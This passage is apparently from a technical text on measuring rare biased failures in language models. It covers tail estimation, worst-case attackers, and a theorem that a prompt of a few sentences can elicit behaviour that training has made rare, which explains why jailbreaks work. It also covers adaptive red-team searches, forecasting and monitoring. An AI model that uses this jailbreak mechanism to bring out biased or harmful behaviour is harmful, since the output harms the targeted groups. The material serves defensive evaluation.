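The failure rate depends on both $b$, which the model determines, and $D$, which the tester chooses. Suppose a model always fails when one particular insult is attached to one particular group, in all 100 sentence frames, and never fails otherwise. If all prompts on the grid have equal weight, its failure rate is 100 in 6.8 million, or 0.0015%, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 1.5% chance of including a failure. The same model has a failure rate of 2% on a forum whose members attach that insult to that group in one prompt out of 50, and 100% for an attacker who has found the combination.

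Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found this dependence in practice in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RareTrap, draws prompts from an artificial distribution and estimates the probability of extreme responses in stages. For example, it might find the most extreme 10% of responses, explore similar prompts, and then find the most extreme 10% of the new responses. Three such stages reach responses with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, using far fewer prompts than direct sampling would need.

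Eshra and colleagues tested for excessively long and repetitive responses, not bias, and their estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. They warn against reading the results as rates in actual use because RareTrap builds its prompts from tokens selected by a mathematical procedure. A tester could adapt the method to bias by using a graded score, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 5, but would need a more natural source of prompts.

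An attacker who has seen the mitigation chooses prompts that are likely to make it fail, rather than drawing them from $D$, so the relevant quantity is the highest $b(x)$ the attacker can find. A sample of ordinary size can't put a useful limit on that maximum, because one bad prompt among millions barely changes the average. Distributionally robust training doesn't solve this either, because it protects only against bad results on groups in the training data.

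A developer can accidentally invalidate a bound in a similar way. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds eight failures, and the developer adjusts the mitigation until all eight disappear. Running the same prompts again will show no failures, but the limit of 0.3% no longer applies. The developer has fitted the mitigation to that sample, so a valid bound requires testing a newly drawn one.

Some certificates cover every attack within a defined class, such as those that change a limited number of tokens or add a suffix, but they require a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million random samples for each prompt, and certifying 50 prompts under all the tested settings took about two weeks on eight GPUs. These certificates also don't cover attacks outside the defined class, such as rewriting the whole prompt.

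### A theorem about behaviour that remains possible

The difficulty might be theoretical as well as practical. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can bring back any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. Jailbreaks of ChatGPT were already common when the first version of the paper appeared in April 2023, and the theorem may explain why they work.

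The proof treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the bad component can be tiny, but it must be above zero. A score for each sentence runs from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The bad component stays bad after every prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$.
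- The components remain distinguishable. Each additional sentence written by the bad component provides, on average, more than $\beta$ units of evidence that it came from that component.

Under these assumptions, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. Its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

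The reason is Bayes' rule. After the model reads a prompt $s$, the odds that it continues as the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If $\beta = 5$, a typical sentence from the bad component multiplies these odds by about $e^5$, or 148. Odds that start at one in a million reach about 3 to 1 after three such sentences and 485 to 1 after four.

The formula implies that reducing a behaviour provides little protection against an attacker. With $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the guaranteed length is 3.5 sentences when $\alpha$ is one in a million and 4.9 when it is one in a billion, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences. A mitigation that halves that component's weight adds about a seventh of a sentence.

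Wolf and colleagues extended the result to other defences. If the developer puts an instruction before the user's text, the length at which an attack is guaranteed to succeed grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. If the system generates $n$ answers and returns the best behaved, that length grows only by $\log n/\beta$, which is less than a sentence and a half for 1,000 answers. In a conversation, the user needs more text because the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component.

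### Objections to the theorem and the reply to them

The estimate depends mostly on the mixture assumption, which implies that the model behaves as if one of two writers had produced the whole text, with the prompt serving as evidence about which one. A real model might ignore part of the prompt or change how it writes halfway through.

A model that can give a biased answer can't necessarily be prompted to give one reliably. Consider a model whose output doesn't depend on its prompt and that writes a biased sentence 1% of the time. Its biased sentences are easy to tell apart from unbiased ones, but no prompt can make them more common. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no component with a fixed weight is biased in every sentence.

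The 2024 version of the paper defends the assumption on the grounds that any distribution can be written as a mixture, for example with one component for each source of training text. This is true, but it doesn't establish that any component stays bad after every prompt, since text from a prejudiced forum might become less prejudiced after a passage that refutes the prejudice. However, the proof needs the component to stay bad only after the particular prompt the attacker uses, which weakens this objection.

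Another objection is that the result is unsurprising, because Bayes' rule implies that a model with a bad component will come to act like that component if an attacker can keep supplying evidence for it. The important question is whether real models fit this description, which mathematics alone can't settle.

Wolf and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to show an undesirable behaviour, used the copy to write prompts, and gave these to the original. In their main example, about agreeableness, the model's output came to resemble the copy's after about three sentences, as their fitted values predicted. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. They repeated the experiment with anti-immigration statements, which are closer to social bias.

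These results support the mechanism, but the fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for a component of the original model. The theorem covers only the first sentence after the prompt, so a model might begin with a biased claim and then correct it. The theorem also assumes fixed weights, and Wolf and colleagues exclude methods that change activations while the model runs, such as the edit for hiring decisions. They found that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the model before alignment training. They conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

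The theorem gives a reason to doubt that a low average rate protects a debiased model against attackers, but it doesn't prove that every debiased model is vulnerable. A mitigation could avoid this vulnerability by removing the behaviour completely or by making the model less responsive to prejudiced text in its prompt. Testers can check the second possibility by adding biased sentences to a prompt one at a time and measuring how fast harmful agreement rises.

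### Adaptive testing

A search that adapts its prompts to the model's answers is closer to how an attacker behaves than random sampling is. A search that finds no failure is hard to interpret, though, because a different search might have found one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can also overstate the risk by finding failures too rare to occur in use.

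A tester can get a valid bound from adaptive testing by treating each complete search as one trial. Suppose the tester draws 100 starting prompts at random and runs an independent search of up to 50 attempts from each. If no search succeeds, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that this method succeeds from at most 3% of starting prompts within 50 attempts. The bound does not cover attackers who have a better method or make more attempts, but it is more relevant to deliberate attacks than a bound from random prompts.

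### Extrapolating to rare outputs

A developer may want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among 100,000 after testing only 1,000. Jones and colleagues estimate this from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they found that approximately

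$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) = c\,\log n + d,$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it shrinks to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst prompt among 100,000 would then produce the behaviour in about 1.7% of its answers, although no prompt in the test came near that rate.

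Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

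They also found that the total risk can be high when no single prompt is very risky. If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a stereotyped answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 86%. A developer who looks only for prompts that are individually likely to produce a stereotyped answer would find none.

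The forecasts depend on new prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study adaptive attackers or changes in what users ask, so a forecast from polite questions may not apply once users start adding insults. They also didn't study social bias. The method would suit harmful agreement better than a difference between two groups, because a single answer can show harmful agreement.

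### Monitoring in use

Monitoring samples the prompts that people send, so developers do not have to guess their distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among these prompts, which could show that a model is getting close to a failure before it happens. A developer could also update the forecast as new kinds of prompt appear.

Rare failures are still hard to detect. If one answer in 10,000 reinforces a stereotype and the developer reviews 1,000 random answers a day, the developer will see a failure about once every ten days. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves under realistic conditions, also loses precision when the behaviour is very rare. A judge model can read far more answers, but when failures are this rare, nearly everything it flags may be a false alarm, so people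 have to check the flagged answers.

Ordinary monitoring also misses bias that shows only in comparisons. If a model suggests a lower salary to a woman than it would to a man, there is no matching answer to compare with hers, which may look reasonable by itself. A developer can take a random sample of real prompts, with users' permission and private details removed, and make identity-flipped copies and control edits. The developer can then run them all through the model. The resulting interval would apply to recent use of that model, so the developer needs a new sample after changing the mitigation or when users change what they ask.
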